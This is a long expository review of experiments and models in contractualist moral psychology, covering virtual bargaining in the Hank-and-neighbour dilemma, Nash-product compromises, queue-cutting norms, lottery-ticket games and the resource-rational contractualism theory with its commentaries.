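In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked American adults to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals, each affecting three equally large groups. In one scenario, the first proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by 51 dollars for one group and 1 dollar for each of the others. The second cuts it by 1 dollar for one group and 101 dollars for each of the others. The third cuts it by 51 dollars for every group. The sum of the three groups' savings is highest under the second proposal, at 203 dollars compared with 153 under the third, but the product of their savings is 13 times higher under the third than under the second. Other scenarios concerned waiting times, travel times and years of life.

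Some participants also saw charts. One showed the sum for each proposal as the area of bars, and another showed the product as the volume of a box. The table gives the answers to the scenarios on which the two rules disagreed, with 216 answers per row. Its last column covers scenarios on which they agreed.

| Charts | Chose the product's favourite | Chose the sum's favourite | Chose the third proposal | Chose the shared favourite when the rules agreed |
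|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |

The product predicted people's choices much better than the sum in every condition, including the one whose chart displayed the sum. But the bottom row suggests that people weren't multiplying. Without charts, they picked the proposal with both the highest product and the highest sum barely more often than chance (33%). Yet when the highest product and highest sum belonged to different proposals, they chose the one with the highest product more than half the time.

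The scenarios may explain this. Every benefit in this set was 1, 51 or 101, so the two rules rank a pair of proposals in opposite orders only when one gives 51 to everyone and the other gives 101 to two groups and 1 to the third. A participant who liked equal shares, or didn't want any group left with almost nothing, would choose the first proposal, which has the higher product, without calculating anything. Asking for a "compromise" also encourages people to look for an option that gives something to everyone.

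Moore and colleagues addressed part of this concern. They found the same trend in a second set of scenarios, with benefits drawn at random from 1 to 101. They also compared the product with a rule that maximises the benefit of the worst-off group, and with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. Participants preferred the product's choice wherever it differed from the choice given by either of these rules. At two settings of the penalty, however, the penalised sum and the product always gave the same choice, so these data can't distinguish the product from a utilitarian sum with a suitable inequality penalty.

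The choice of rule may also make little difference to most predictions. Moore and colleagues recast three existing data sets as problems of this kind and counted how often the rules led to different choices. The choices differed in 0.7% of 12,600 Moral Machine cases and in 3 of 291 cases from a second data set. For the third, the published table lists 15%, but its counts (1,521 of 98,694) give 1.5%. A model that used the wrong rule would lose about one percentage point of accuracy on such data.

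### A stranger offers Hank a million dollars

Levine and her colleagues tested virtual bargaining on a case that no ordinary rule was designed for. A wealthy stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the house blue. Under the property rule, Hank should refuse. But if the offer were a million dollars, a neighbour who received a good share of it would probably be glad to have a blue house.

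Each of the 360 participants read that Hank was either offered $100, $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million, or told that his son would be killed if he refused. They then judged each of ten kinds of damage with a yes or no. Hank might paint the neighbour's mailbox, either side of the front door, or the whole house. He might cut down a tree, break all the windows, spill bleach on the lawn, smear dog faeces on the steps, paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter, or demolish the house. Another 100 people estimated the smallest payment an owner would take to allow each kind of damage.

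The rival models make different predictions about two things, namely when Hank may accept and how much he then owes the neighbour:

| Model | Effect of a larger offer on approval | Effect of worse damage on approval | What Hank should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | None | None | No prediction |
| Lenient rule | None | Lowers it | No prediction |
| Total welfare | Raises it | Lowers it | Any amount |
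| Total welfare, with money worth less to the rich | Raises it | Lowers it | Half the offer, for nearly all damage |
| Hank's own preferences, including some concern for others | Raises it | Lowers it | The cost of the damage, up to the whole offer |
| Agreement | Raises it | Lowers it | Half the offer or the cost of the damage, up to the whole offer |

The researchers took the share of participants who approved of each combination of offer and damage, $p$, and fitted a regression to its log odds. They left out the threat to Hank's son because it has no price. For compensation they used the 90th percentile of the estimates, on the assumption that people want to be confident that the neighbour would accept. The result was

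$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{constant} + 0.136\,\log(\text{offer}) - 0.212\,\log(\text{compensation})$$

Both effects were highly significant. If the logarithms are natural, making the offer ten times as large multiplies the odds of approval by 1.37, which would raise a 30% approval rate to 37%. Making the damage ten times as expensive multiplies the odds by 0.61. The two rule-based models can't explain the effect of the offer, but the other four models can.

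### Most participants refused every time

Most participants (59.7%) judged every case they saw impermissible, as the strict rule predicts. The researchers then repeated the regression on 123 people who had approved at least once (this number seems to exclude those who read about the threat). The effects of the offer (coefficient 0.073) and compensation (−0.359) both remained significant.

Removing the people who always refused made the effect of the damage stronger but reduced the effect of the offer by almost half. If these people had been equally common at every offer, both effects should have become stronger, which suggests that blanket refusals were more common when the offer was small. Each participant saw only one offer, so a person who rejected all ten kinds of damage for 100 dollars might have accepted some of them for a million. The 59.7% therefore probably includes people who would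 break the rule for enough money. Levine and colleagues also point out that some refusers may have imagined a negotiation and concluded that the neighbour would be furious.

The 2024 paper gives no figure for the variance that the regression explains. An earlier report on the same data does give a correlation. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Contractualist Moral Decision-Making*, used the formula

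$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma\,(\text{offer}-\beta\,\text{compensation})}}$$

with both amounts converted into utilities by raising them to the power 0.25. This makes large sums less impressive, so that 1 million dollars is worth only about three times as much as 10,000. The parameter $\beta$ adds something for the neighbour's trouble, and $\gamma$ sets how sharply approval rises once the offer covers this total.

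The formula's predictions correlated with the data at 0.935, which corresponds to 87% of the variance. The correlation is high, but it includes the ten cases in which a stranger threatens Hank's son. More than 90% of participants approved of giving in to the threat, whereas approval of taking money levelled off at around 60%. Ten averages far from the other fifty can raise a correlation considerably, and a model based only on whether a life was at stake would also have predicted those ten well. The researchers set the value of the son's life by hand, at the equivalent of 20 million dollars, and did not test the formula on new offers or new kinds of damage.

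The formula subtracts a weighted cost from a benefit, and nothing in it is specific to agreements. A utilitarian could use the same equation, so its fit isn't evidence for virtual bargaining over a model based on outcomes.

### What Hank owes his neighbour

To separate the remaining models, the researchers asked how much Hank should pay the neighbour if he accepted. Many participants chose exactly half of the offer, whatever the damage. When the offer was at least 10,000 dollars, others gave amounts that rose with the cost of the damage. When the offer was too small to cover the damage, many said Hank should hand over all of it. The agreement model is the only one in the table that predicts all three kinds of answer.

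It achieves this partly by allowing several answers to the same question. It doesn't predict how many people will choose each amount, or who will choose which. The Nash product would give a sharper prediction. If the offer is $m$, the damage costs the neighbour $c$ and Hank pays $x$, then Hank gains $m - x$ and the neighbour gains $x - c$. The product of their gains is highest when

$$x = \frac{m+c}{2}$$

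For an offer of 10,000 dollars and damage of 4,000, this gives the neighbour 7,000 dollars, so each man gains 3,000. If they split the offer evenly, Hank would gain 5,000 and the neighbour only 1,000. When the offer is a million and the damage costs 5,000, the two methods give the neighbour nearly the same amount, 502,500 and 500,000 dollars. Mid-sized offers would therefore show whether people are dividing the gains from a bargain or halving the money.

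The observed payments could also come from a mix of two rival models, if some participants equalised wealth and others cared somewhat about the neighbour. Levine and her colleagues designed another study to rule this out. In it, Hank picks a stranger's address from the phone book and can earn a million dollars by painting that house. It belongs to Steve, whom he has no time to contact. That morning, Hank read that painters had mistakenly repainted the house of another stranger, Carol. If Hank only cared about people with unwanted paint on their houses, he should treat Steve and Carol alike, and if he wanted the money to do the most good, he should give it to charity.

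Of the 163 participants who passed the control questions, 42.3% said Hank's best option was to accept and pay Steve, and 41.7% said he should refuse. About 10% wanted him to pay both Steve and Carol, 3.7% thought he should keep everything, 1.8% chose charity, and nobody wanted him to pay Carol alone. This is strong evidence against both rivals in their pure forms. However, the familiar rule that you owe compensation to someone whose property you damage would produce the same pattern, since Hank painted Steve's house and did nothing to Carol's.

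An experiment from the 2018 report helps to distinguish compensation from bargaining. In one version, Hank could earn a million dollars by painting his neighbour's house. In another, someone else painted it by accident and a stranger gave Hank a million dollars with no conditions. Participants were about equally likely in both versions to say that Hank should give the neighbour something. In the accident version, nearly all of them suggested a small amount, enough to repaint the house, and almost nobody suggested splitting the money. Equal splits were common only when Hank's profit depended on using the neighbour's house, so participants seem to have thought that this entitled the neighbour to a share. Each version had only about fifty participants.

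Levine and colleagues also asked 24 people to explain in their own words what Hank should do. About three quarters said he should accept, and 61% of these mentioned paying the neighbour unprompted. Yet only 43% of the sample thought there was an ethical way to accept. One participant wrote that accepting wasn't ethical but that the neighbour would make fun of Hank for turning down a million dollars. For some people, then, what the neighbour would agree to differs from what is ethical, so a model that predicts the first may not predict the second.

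### Does it matter who the neighbour is?

If people imagine a negotiation, their judgment should depend on whom Hank would negotiate with. Levine and her colleagues told some participants that the neighbour was very reasonable and would probably agree, especially if agreeing left him better off. They told others that he was very unreasonable and incredibly protective of his house, and would probably refuse even if he thought he would benefit.

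A first study of 145 people was inconclusive (p = 0.055), but in a replication with 582, participants were clearly more likely to say that Hank should accept and share the money when the neighbour was reasonable. Across both samples, the neighbour's description accounts for about 9% of the variance in whether people chose this answer, similar to the effect of changing the number of interested people in the first fishing-hook experiment.

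This is the most direct evidence that expected agreement affects judgments, because Hank's offer and the damage stayed the same. An outcome model could explain part of the effect, since an owner who is very protective of his house suffers more when someone paints it. The experiment also provides limited evidence about how people simulate negotiations, because the story told participants how each neighbour would probably respond.

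### Some people bargain only when the stakes are high

The mixture of refusals and payments leaves open whether each person uses a fixed method. *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a probabilistic model. The researchers gave participants a case that could be judged by following a standard rule or by working out what two people would agree to, and varied how much was at stake. Because simulating a negotiation takes effort, they expected people to do it mainly when a mistake would have serious consequences.

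About a third of participants fitted this description, following the rule when the stakes were low and bargaining when they were high. The model of someone who always follows the rule best described another third, and the model of someone who always bargains best described the rest. The opposite model, in which people bargain when the stakes are low and follow the rule when they are high, did not fit the data.

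That failure rules out the idea that people switch methods in just any direction, but a simpler explanation could still account for the people who switched. Someone might always give the rule the same weight and approve of breaking it whenever the benefits exceed that weight. This person would also appear to follow the rule at low stakes and abandon it at high ones, without changing methods or imagining a negotiation. To test between these explanations, researchers could raise the benefit to Hank while making clear that the neighbour would still refuse. Someone weighing benefits against the rule would become more willing to break it, while someone imagining a negotiation would not.

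### Bargaining over a place in the queue

Queues are a more familiar test, with a simple rule against cutting. Awad and colleagues studied queues at delis, airports and bathrooms. A slightly more flexible rule would let people cut unless they want the main service, such as buying food at the deli. Under that rule, a customer who dropped a spoon could go to the front, but not one who wants another soda. But approval varied by degree across the 25 situations instead of falling into two groups, which the researchers took as a sign that participants weren't using a simple rule.

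Graded averages are weak evidence for that conclusion, because a mixture of people following different all-or-nothing rules would also produce them. Approval was related to the expected burden on other people, but the benefit to the person cutting in had no detectable influence. This result is more informative because both should matter in a bargain, where a larger benefit leaves more room for a deal.

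White, Bhui and colleagues (2024), in *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles*, calculated when self-interested people would agree to let others in. Someone in a queue gains nothing by letting a stranger go first today. But if people queue repeatedly, each of them might accept a practice of giving way to those in a hurry, in the hope of benefiting from it later. Game theorists had shown that such a practice can sustain itself when

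$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \geq \frac{c_L}{c_H-c_L}\cdot\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $c_H$ is how bad waiting is for someone in a hurry, and $c_L$ is how bad it is for everyone else. The share of people in a hurry is $\alpha$, and $\delta$ measures how much people care about future queues, from 0 (not at all) to nearly 1 (almost as much as about this one). If waiting is five times as bad for those in a hurry and half of people are in a hurry, the right side equals 1 and the practice works when $\delta$ is at least 0.5. If only one person in ten is in a hurry, $\delta$ must be at least 0.74.

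White and his colleagues calculated the strength of the potential agreement as the left side minus the right side. They tested this measure with stories about schoolchildren queuing for snacks, in which one child has a reason to go straight to the front. Participants judged whether cutting in was OK, and they or other participants rated how bad waiting would be for the child and how often such a situation arises. The model combined the strength of the agreement with a yes-or-no feature for whether the child would get a snack by cutting in. A second study added how long the child had already waited and how much of the snack they had already received. For example, one child had queued properly but been given a bag of half-crushed cookies.

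The full models correlated with average approval at above 0.9 in both studies. The researchers compared them with simpler versions using the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which resembles the AIC but usually charges more for each parameter. Lower is better. In the first study, with 48 participants, the scores were:

| Model | Parameters | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the agreement only | 2 | 0.9 |
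| Whether the child gets a snack only | 2 | −12.5 |
| Both | 3 | −21.2 |
| Ordinary regression on the same information | 4 | −16.1 |

The snack feature alone predicts far better than the agreement alone. White and colleagues interpret the feature as a shortcut that people have learned from earlier bargains, real or imagined, but it is also simply a rule that nobody gets a snack without waiting for it. Adding the agreement to this rule improves the BIC by 8.7, which is substantial evidence that the agreement contributes something. The game-theoretic formula also predicted better than a regression on the same ratings, so how the formula combines the ratings seems to matter.

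However, the model makes the peculiar prediction that, other things equal, a very rare emergency is a worse excuse than a fairly common one. When almost nobody is ever in a hurry, people who give way can't expect to need the favour themselves, so the practice of giving way is hardest to sustain. Universalization implies the opposite, since an exception that almost nobody uses does almost no harm. The published comparison doesn't test this difference separately. All the correlations come from the same stories that the researchers used to fit the models. White and his colleagues also describe large differences between participants that their model treats as chance.

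### Decisions with real money

Everything so far concerns what people say about imaginary characters. In *Contractualist Moral Decision Making*, Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun (2021) turned Hank's dilemma into a game with real prizes. The first player has three lottery tickets and the second has two. Five more are available only if the first player destroys one of the second player's tickets. The first player can refuse, keep all five new tickets, share them with the second player, or choose a "donate" option that yields the highest total expected payoff. Sharing makes the second player better off if he receives at least two tickets, since one only replaces the ticket he lost.

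Most participants judged sharing the most morally acceptable choice. When deciding for themselves, many shared and many kept everything, while far fewer refused or donated. In two control conditions, the researchers made it less natural to see the second player as affected by the decision, and the agreement model then fitted judgments and decisions less well. A general taste for equality is therefore unlikely to explain all of the sharing. The main results were the same when monetary tokens replaced the lottery tickets.

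In another study, participants first said what the two players would choose if they could talk and decide together. They then more often made decisions consistent with that agreement. This shows that imagining a negotiation can change what people do, but not that they imagine one unprompted. Having just named an option may also have made participants more likely to choose it.

Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun (2022), in *Contractualist Concerns Shape Moral Decisions and Moral Judgments*, reported five preregistered experiments with 3,636 participants and concluded that contractualist concerns "heavily shape" decisions in the game. The later journal article, *Contractualist tendencies and reasoning in moral judgment and decision making* (2024), covers five experiments with 4,103 participants and is more cautious. Many participants made the choice that an agreement would recommend, but the article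 distinguishes this from reasoning about agreements, which seems to have influenced some of them. Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental and Computational Analysis of Agreement-based Moral Cognition*, fitted a simple computational model to decisions in a similar task and argued that the model needs an agreement-based process to capture the details of what people did.

### What agreement adds to outcomes and rules

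According to *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, virtual bargaining explains key aspects of the judgments about Hank that models based on utilities or rules can't. This is true of each of those models alone, but a fairer comparison would be with a model that combines them. The combined model would weigh the stranger's offer against the damage, subtract a penalty for breaking the property rule, and include a rule that people pay for any damage they cause. It would predict the effects of offer and damage, the many refusals, the payments that match the cost of repairs, and the preference for paying Steve over Carol. Levine and her colleagues didn't fit such a model or test whether adding virtual bargaining improved its predictions.

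It could not easily explain why people split the million dollars evenly when Hank used the neighbour's house but not when the damage was an accident, or why they judged the same act differently depending on whether the neighbour would agree to it. These findings are the best reasons to think that agreement has predictive power of its own, although neither study measured how much. The closest thing to a measurement comes from the video game about queuing for water, where adding universalizability to actual outcomes modestly improved predictions. The gain for one-to-one bargains could be larger or smaller.

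Even splits might also reflect a belief in equal shares. In a real negotiation, the person who can more easily walk away gets more, so the two explanations predict different splits when one side is stronger. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman, in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, note that many people have egalitarian intuitions, which conflict with the idea that moral judgments follow bargaining power. They suggest that whether judgments follow bargaining power depends on whether the logic of bargaining drives the interaction.

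The models also don't predict how the strength of the rule varies. Six in ten participants rejected every offer when asked whether Hank could accept, about four in ten preferred refusal when paying Steve was one of the listed options, and few refused in the lottery game. Some of this variation comes from how the researchers asked, and some probably comes from how seriously people take a house compared with a lottery ticket.

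Levine and her colleagues chose fantastical stories so that participants couldn't rely on a ready-made answer. Such stories are a good test of whether people can reason about agreements at all, but they make agreement unusually easy to predict. Only one person stands to lose, his loss can be valued in money, and there is enough money to cover it many times over. He also can't be reached, whereas in ordinary life people can often ask the person affected.

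When people do ask for agreement, the other person may refuse. In the Reddit posts about everyday conflicts, the most common type of dilemma was doing something that the other person in a relationship disapproves of. A model that required the other person's agreement would classify nearly all of these acts as wrong, including the ones that most readers would defend. To avoid this, the model could exclude unreasonable objections, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon does when he asks whether anyone could *reasonably* reject a policy. But then someone has to specify which objections are reasonable. The experimenters specified this in the story about Hank's neighbour, but when a partner objects to a holiday with friends, deciding whether the objection is reasonable is most of the moral judgment that the model was supposed to predict.

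## Can one resource-rational theory unite rules, outcomes and agreements?

Many participants in the studies of fishing hooks and blue houses gave the same answer whatever the details. Others seemed to weigh outcomes or imagine what the people affected would agree to. Levine and colleagues explain this mixture by the effort that thinking takes, in a theory called *resource-rational contractualism*, first published in October 2024. On their account, the ideal moral judgment is the one that rational bargainers would agree to. Rules, weighted outcomes, universalization and virtual bargaining are ways to approximate it with less effort.

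If Levine and her colleagues are right, the models in the previous sections are compatible. A short description of moral judgment would need only the ideal, the list of approximations and an account of when people use each one. They call this a "triple theory", after the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that the best versions of rule-based, outcome-based and contractualist ethics agree far more often than they disagree. Parfit was writing about what is right, whereas the psychological theory is about how people judge.

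### Nine ways to find an agreement

In the ideal case, everyone affected would meet and negotiate about the situation in front of them. People can save effort by changing the process: they can simulate the negotiation, or reuse the result of an earlier one. They can also make the agreement more general, so that it settles how much each person's welfare counts or lays down a rule for a whole class of situations. Combining the two gives nine methods:

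| What the agreement covers | Actual bargaining | Simulated bargaining | Stored results |
|---|---|---|---|
| This case | Negotiating on the spot | Virtual bargaining | Precedent |
| How much each person's welfare counts | Negotiating the weights | Implied valuation | Familiar welfare weights |
| How to act in cases of this kind | Negotiating rules | Universalization | Familiar rules and norms |

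Implied valuation means predicting whether an act will make someone feel undervalued. Levine and colleagues give the example of an employee whose boss celebrates a colleague's birthday but not his. He is upset mainly because the boss seems to value him so little. Precedent is simpler. If a student arrives five minutes late on the first day and nobody comments, but loses credit for doing the same on the second, the student will feel unfairly treated.

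Models that weigh outcomes belong in the middle row. On this theory, the weights are the terms of earlier, often unspoken agreements, so they should change with people's roles. A kindergarten teacher puts his pupils' needs ahead of his parents' at work and does the reverse when he visits his parents for the holidays. A model with one fixed weight per person can't represent this change.

Stored rules require the least computation, because applying one involves neither simulating a negotiation nor forecasting consequences. A useful rule has to be general enough to apply often and specific enough to be right most of the time. A rule against stealing from a particular woman in a particular café on 7 May would never be wrong, but it would apply too rarely to save any effort. The rule "Don't do anything" is too general, since it covers every situation and is often wrong.

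### When a better method is worth its cost

The 2024 article describes the choice between methods in words. In their 2025 paper on AI, Levine and colleagues turn it into a formula, in which a person picks the method $m$ from the available set $M$ that achieves

$$\max_{m \in M}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right]$$

Here $x_m$ is the arrangement the method leads to, and $\Delta u_i$ is how much person $i$ gains from it compared with not cooperating. The product is the Nash product from the previous section. The cost $C$ includes the effort of thinking, remembering a rule and getting information from other people.

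An invented case shows how the choice depends on stakes and costs. Hank can earn money by altering his neighbour's house. There is an 80% chance that she would agree, and in that case each of them gains $s$ points. If he goes ahead and she would have refused, he gains $s$ and she loses $s/2$. He has three options:

- Follow the rule against touching other people's property. This costs nothing, and nobody gains.
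- Imagine her answer, at a cost of 10. Hank concludes that she would agree, and he is wrong one time in five.
- Track her down and ask, at a cost of 40. He always learns the true answer.

Imagining her answer has an expected product of $0.8s^2 - 0.2 \cdot s \cdot s/2$, or $0.7s^2$. Asking has an expected product of $0.8s^2$. After subtracting the costs, the scores are:

| Gain to each ($s$) | Follow the rule | Imagine her answer | Ask her | Best method |
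|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −7.2 | −36.8 | Rule |
| 10 | 0 | 60 | 40 | Imagining |
| 20 | 0 | 270 | 280 | Asking |

The best method depends on costs as well as stakes. If the neighbour were easier to reach and asking cost only 15, asking would score 65 in the middle row, higher than imagining.

The pattern also depends on how bad mistakes are. Suppose an unwanted alteration costs the neighbour $5s$ instead of $s/2$. Imagining her answer then has an expected product of $-0.2s^2$, which is worse than following the rule, so if Hank can't reach her, he should follow the rule at any stakes. In air-traffic control, for example, a misunderstanding could kill hundreds of people, so pilots and controllers rely on fixed rules instead of improvising a bargain. Higher stakes therefore favour more effortful methods only if those methods are accurate enough.

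The formula has two technical problems. The Nash product alone ranks options the same way whatever units we use for each person's gains, but subtracting a cost makes the ranking depend on those units. If we measured the neighbour's gains and losses in units a tenth as large, every product would be ten times bigger and the costs would stay the same. In the top row of the table, imagining her answer would then score 18 and beat the rule, although nothing about the situation had changed. The second problem is that the product of two losses is positive, so an arrangement in which each person loses 10 points scores 100, the same as one in which each gains 10. Real negotiators would reject the arrangement with losses, but a mistaken simulation could recommend it.

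Levine and colleagues present the formula as one of several ways to express the theory, so a better version could fix both problems. They also say future work needs to specify how many resources each method uses and how accurate it is. The experiment in their 2025 paper tested language models, not people, so it doesn't help with this.

### Which predictions have researchers tested?

The 2024 article lists three circumstances in which people should use more effortful methods. They should do so when the situation is unusual and old agreements may fit badly, when the stakes are high, or when they would personally gain from it. For example, if two colleagues want the same vacant office, the one who would lose under a seniority rule but has more leverage in a negotiation has a reason to question the rule.

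The theory also implies that people can reason backwards from rules to the reasons for them. Imagine a village where anyone may take unlimited water from a nearby well, but only one bucket a week from a distant one, unless they are pregnant or sick. A visitor could guess that the distant water is scarce and probably cleaner. The table compares these and two other predictions with the evidence:

| Prediction | Evidence |
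|---|---|
| People use more effortful methods when the stakes are high | About a third of participants did in the study by Trujillo and colleagues |
| People use more effortful methods in unusual situations | No direct test |
| People question a rule when they would gain from renegotiating it | No direct test |
| People infer others' preferences and the purpose of a rule from the rule itself | Indirect: in the queue videos, participants mostly ignored the rule where a queue served no purpose |
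| People use universalization to choose rules, not only to judge acts | Existing studies cover only acts |
| Children's judgments change as they learn to reason about agreements | Circumstantial |

The evidence on stakes is the most direct, but two thirds of the participants in that study always followed the rule or always bargained. Resource-rational contractualism can accommodate them by assuming that bargaining takes some people a lot of effort and others almost none. Researchers would have to measure that effort separately to test the assumption.

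Other findings fit the theory less well. A stranger's offer of a million dollars to paint a neighbour's house is very unusual and puts a lot of money at stake, yet a large share of participants rejected it. Many people also refuse to sacrifice one person in trolley-type dilemmas, even though several lives are at stake.

A defender of the theory could reply that following a rule against killing is sensible because breaking it would be disastrous if the calculation were wrong. They could also reply that participants lose nothing by answering carelessly about imaginary people, so they should use the method that takes the least effort. Both replies are reasonable, but the first relies on the stakes for the characters and the second on the stakes for the participant. Unless researchers decide in advance which stakes count, the theory can explain either result.

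Effort may also be only part of the explanation. Someone who refuses to sacrifice a person may seem more trustworthy, which is a reason to follow the rule even with plenty of time to think. Kardos argues more generally in *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which moral process people use. One sign he points to is that judgments based on stored results persist.

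### No fitted model covers several data sets

The theory would unite the earlier models in a measurable sense if one set of assumptions predicted several kinds of data. Researchers would need to estimate the welfare weights, the strength of each rule, and the effort and accuracy of each method. They could then use the same estimates to predict judgments about fishing hooks, queues and blue houses, without refitting them for each case.

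Nobody seems to have built a single resource-rational model that unites rules, outcomes and agreements, so the unified theory is still a proposal. The 2024 article fits no model to data, and the 2025 paper does not specify the costs. The closest attempt, by Trujillo and colleagues, covers one type of case and two of the nine methods. The good fits in the previous sections came from separate models, each with its own fitted parameters.

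A good fit to all of these data sets would prove little if the effort assigned to each method could vary freely. A model could then make a different method the least effortful in each data set, and it would always fit at least as well as the best of the nine methods alone. It would be more convincing to estimate the effort in one task, perhaps from how long people take to answer, and then use those estimates to predict what share of people will follow a rule in another task. This would test whether the theory adds anything to a list of separate models.

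### Are bargains what people consider moral?

In June 2026, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the theory. Levine and her colleagues use them to revise the theory in their response, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), which groups their replies into extensions, challenges and wider applications. The 2024 article had already addressed several of the objections.

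The most direct evidence against the theory comes from Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*. They asked participants about two scenarios with outcomes that are rational according to game theory. More than 80% considered the outcome immoral in one scenario, and a plurality did in the other. This can be reconciled with the health proposals in the previous section, where participants mostly chose the option with the highest Nash product. Those participants were choosing the "best compromise", and people can think a compromise is the best available without considering it moral.

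Two scenarios are a small sample, and the commentary also treats Nash equilibria as agreements. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own choice, but the players might not have agreed to the result. Levine and colleagues explicitly allow for bargains that aren't equilibria. They use the Nash product only as an illustration and note that other solutions exist. Evidence against the product therefore wouldn't refute the theory, but this flexibility makes the ideal less definite.

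A deeper objection is that the Nash product favors the person with more bargaining power. Suppose two people can divide 100 dollars, and if they fail to agree, the first gets 60 dollars and the second gets nothing. Maximizing the Nash product gives the first person 80 dollars and the second 20, so that each gains 20 compared with no agreement. The first person would reject an equal split, because they would get more by walking away.

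Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, argue that the theory confuses two traditions. Contractarians, following Thomas Hobbes, derive morality from deals between self-interested people. Contractualists, following Immanuel Kant, ask what people would agree to if they respected one another as equals, according to *Contractualist Moral Cognition*. Only contractarianism lets the stronger party determine the result by threatening to walk away. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar want to add standards of fairness and differences between individuals to the model. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest modifying it to centre on impartial deliberation.

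Levine and her colleagues concede much of this in their 2024 article. They describe a worker who accepts terrible pay and conditions because every alternative is worse. Both sides gain from the deal, so the theory implies that it is acceptable, but many people object to it. The researchers suggest that a broader agreement might explain this disapproval. People who negotiate rules for a whole society don't know whether they will be in the stronger or weaker position next time, so they may prefer rules that treat everyone equally. This could work, but the prediction then depends on whether we imagine a negotiation over one job or over society's rules, and the theory doesn't specify which negotiation people imagine when they judge a labour contract.

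### People who can't bargain

Some moral judgments concern those who can't take part in a negotiation. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that Levine and her colleagues understate how many such judgments their theory fails to explain. Some of the driverless-car data are hard to reconcile with the theory, such as visitors' strong preference for saving children, who have less bargaining power than adults.

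The 2024 article excludes some judgments from the theory altogether, including the condemnation of harmless acts, such as eating certain foods, and the duty to care for one's own children. For generosity towards strangers who have nothing to offer in return, it suggests several possible explanations:

- People overextend a habit, like a shopkeeper who is as polite to a tourist as to his regular customers.
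- They want a reputation for generosity among people who can reward it.
- They imagine an agreement between people who don't know what position in society they will have.
- The judgment has a source other than agreement, such as the evolution of care for relatives.

Each explanation is plausible for some cases, but together they make the theory hard to refute, because almost any concern for a powerless stranger fits at least one of them. The commentaries also raise the question of falsifiability. A theory of moral judgment has to be flexible, since people often make exceptions to rules and revise them. But to be testable, it must also predict when people will make an exception.

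The theory makes some risky predictions if researchers fix its assumptions in advance. For example, a group of participants who bargained only at low stakes would have been a serious problem for the version that Trujillo and colleagues tested. Researchers could also test the theory by varying time pressure. If people limit bargaining because of the thinking it requires, those in a hurry should follow the rule more often in the same case, and those with more time should move towards what the parties would agree to.

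### Does anyone imagine a negotiation?

One commentary accepts that moral cognition is contractualist but denies that it works by simulating a bargain. Evolution or culture could have shaped people's intuitions to match fair agreements without anyone thinking about agreements, as some evolutionary theories propose. In most experiments so far, such intuitions would produce the same answers as a simulated bargain.

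Levine and her colleagues argue in the 2024 article that evolution is too slow to explain how people adapt to new situations. During the COVID pandemic, for instance, people began with broad rules such as wearing a mask at all times, and within months they worked out exceptions for small groups and being outdoors. This shows that people revise rules quickly, but they could have done so by weighing the risks. The experiment in which Hank's neighbour was either reasonable or very protective of his house is better evidence that people consider what a particular person would accept, although participants could have used the description without simulating a conversation. Research on negotiation finds that people are often too egocentric to simulate the other side well.

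Another objection is that people experience many moral norms as imposed from outside and don't feel free to change or ignore them, whereas the parties to a deal can always renegotiate. The theory can partly explain this. People learn most rules from others and store them without the reasons behind them, so someone who learned the result of a bargain in childhood needn't experience it as a bargain. But the theory would still need to explain why table manners and traffic rules, which people also learn this way, seem much easier to change than a prohibition on cruelty.

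It also doesn't specify what form an agreement takes in the mind, so researchers can't calculate how much effort it takes to store or apply one, or predict when people will replace a long list of special cases with a general rule. People might represent agreements as something like computer programs that can handle uncertainty, so that a rule could allow an act if the other person very probably wants it. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) proposes a different formalism, based on Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection, in which virtual bargaining consists of exchanging and comparing reasons. Neither proposal yet provides the estimates of effort that the selection rule requires.

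### Which ideal do the shortcuts approximate?

Other psychologists have long argued that moral rules are low-effort approximations too, but of what would maximize welfare. Levine and her colleagues reply that agreement better explains how people think about property and promises. People consider it wrong to take something from its owner, though doing so would often increase total welfare. A promise binds until both sides agree to drop it, even if breaking it would do slightly more good. A utilitarian could answer that everyone benefits in the long run from secure property and reliable promises. Lloyd likewise thinks that the 2024 article overstates how much rival theories fail to explain. In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier compare contractualism with global consequentialism, the view that acts, rules and motives should all be judged by their consequences, and with expected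 choiceworthiness, which means weighting the verdicts of different moral theories by how likely each theory is to be true.

Much of the existing data can't settle this dispute. In almost all of the Moral Machine cases that Moore and colleagues examined, the sum and the product of people's benefits favour the same choice, so a person approximating either ideal would give almost the same answers.

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) shows that limited resources could produce the same variety of methods even if the ideal is not agreement. It represents a moral situation as a network of people or groups, with links between those who influence each other. The ideal judgment adds up the welfare of everyone in the network over all future time, including terms for the relationships between them, and gives later effects less weight.

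Nobody could calculate this in full. A person has to choose how many people and links to distinguish, which is the *breadth* $b$ of their reasoning, and how many steps ahead to follow the consequences, which is its *depth* $H$. The simplest version of the model has

$$\text{cost} = \alpha b + \beta b H^p$$

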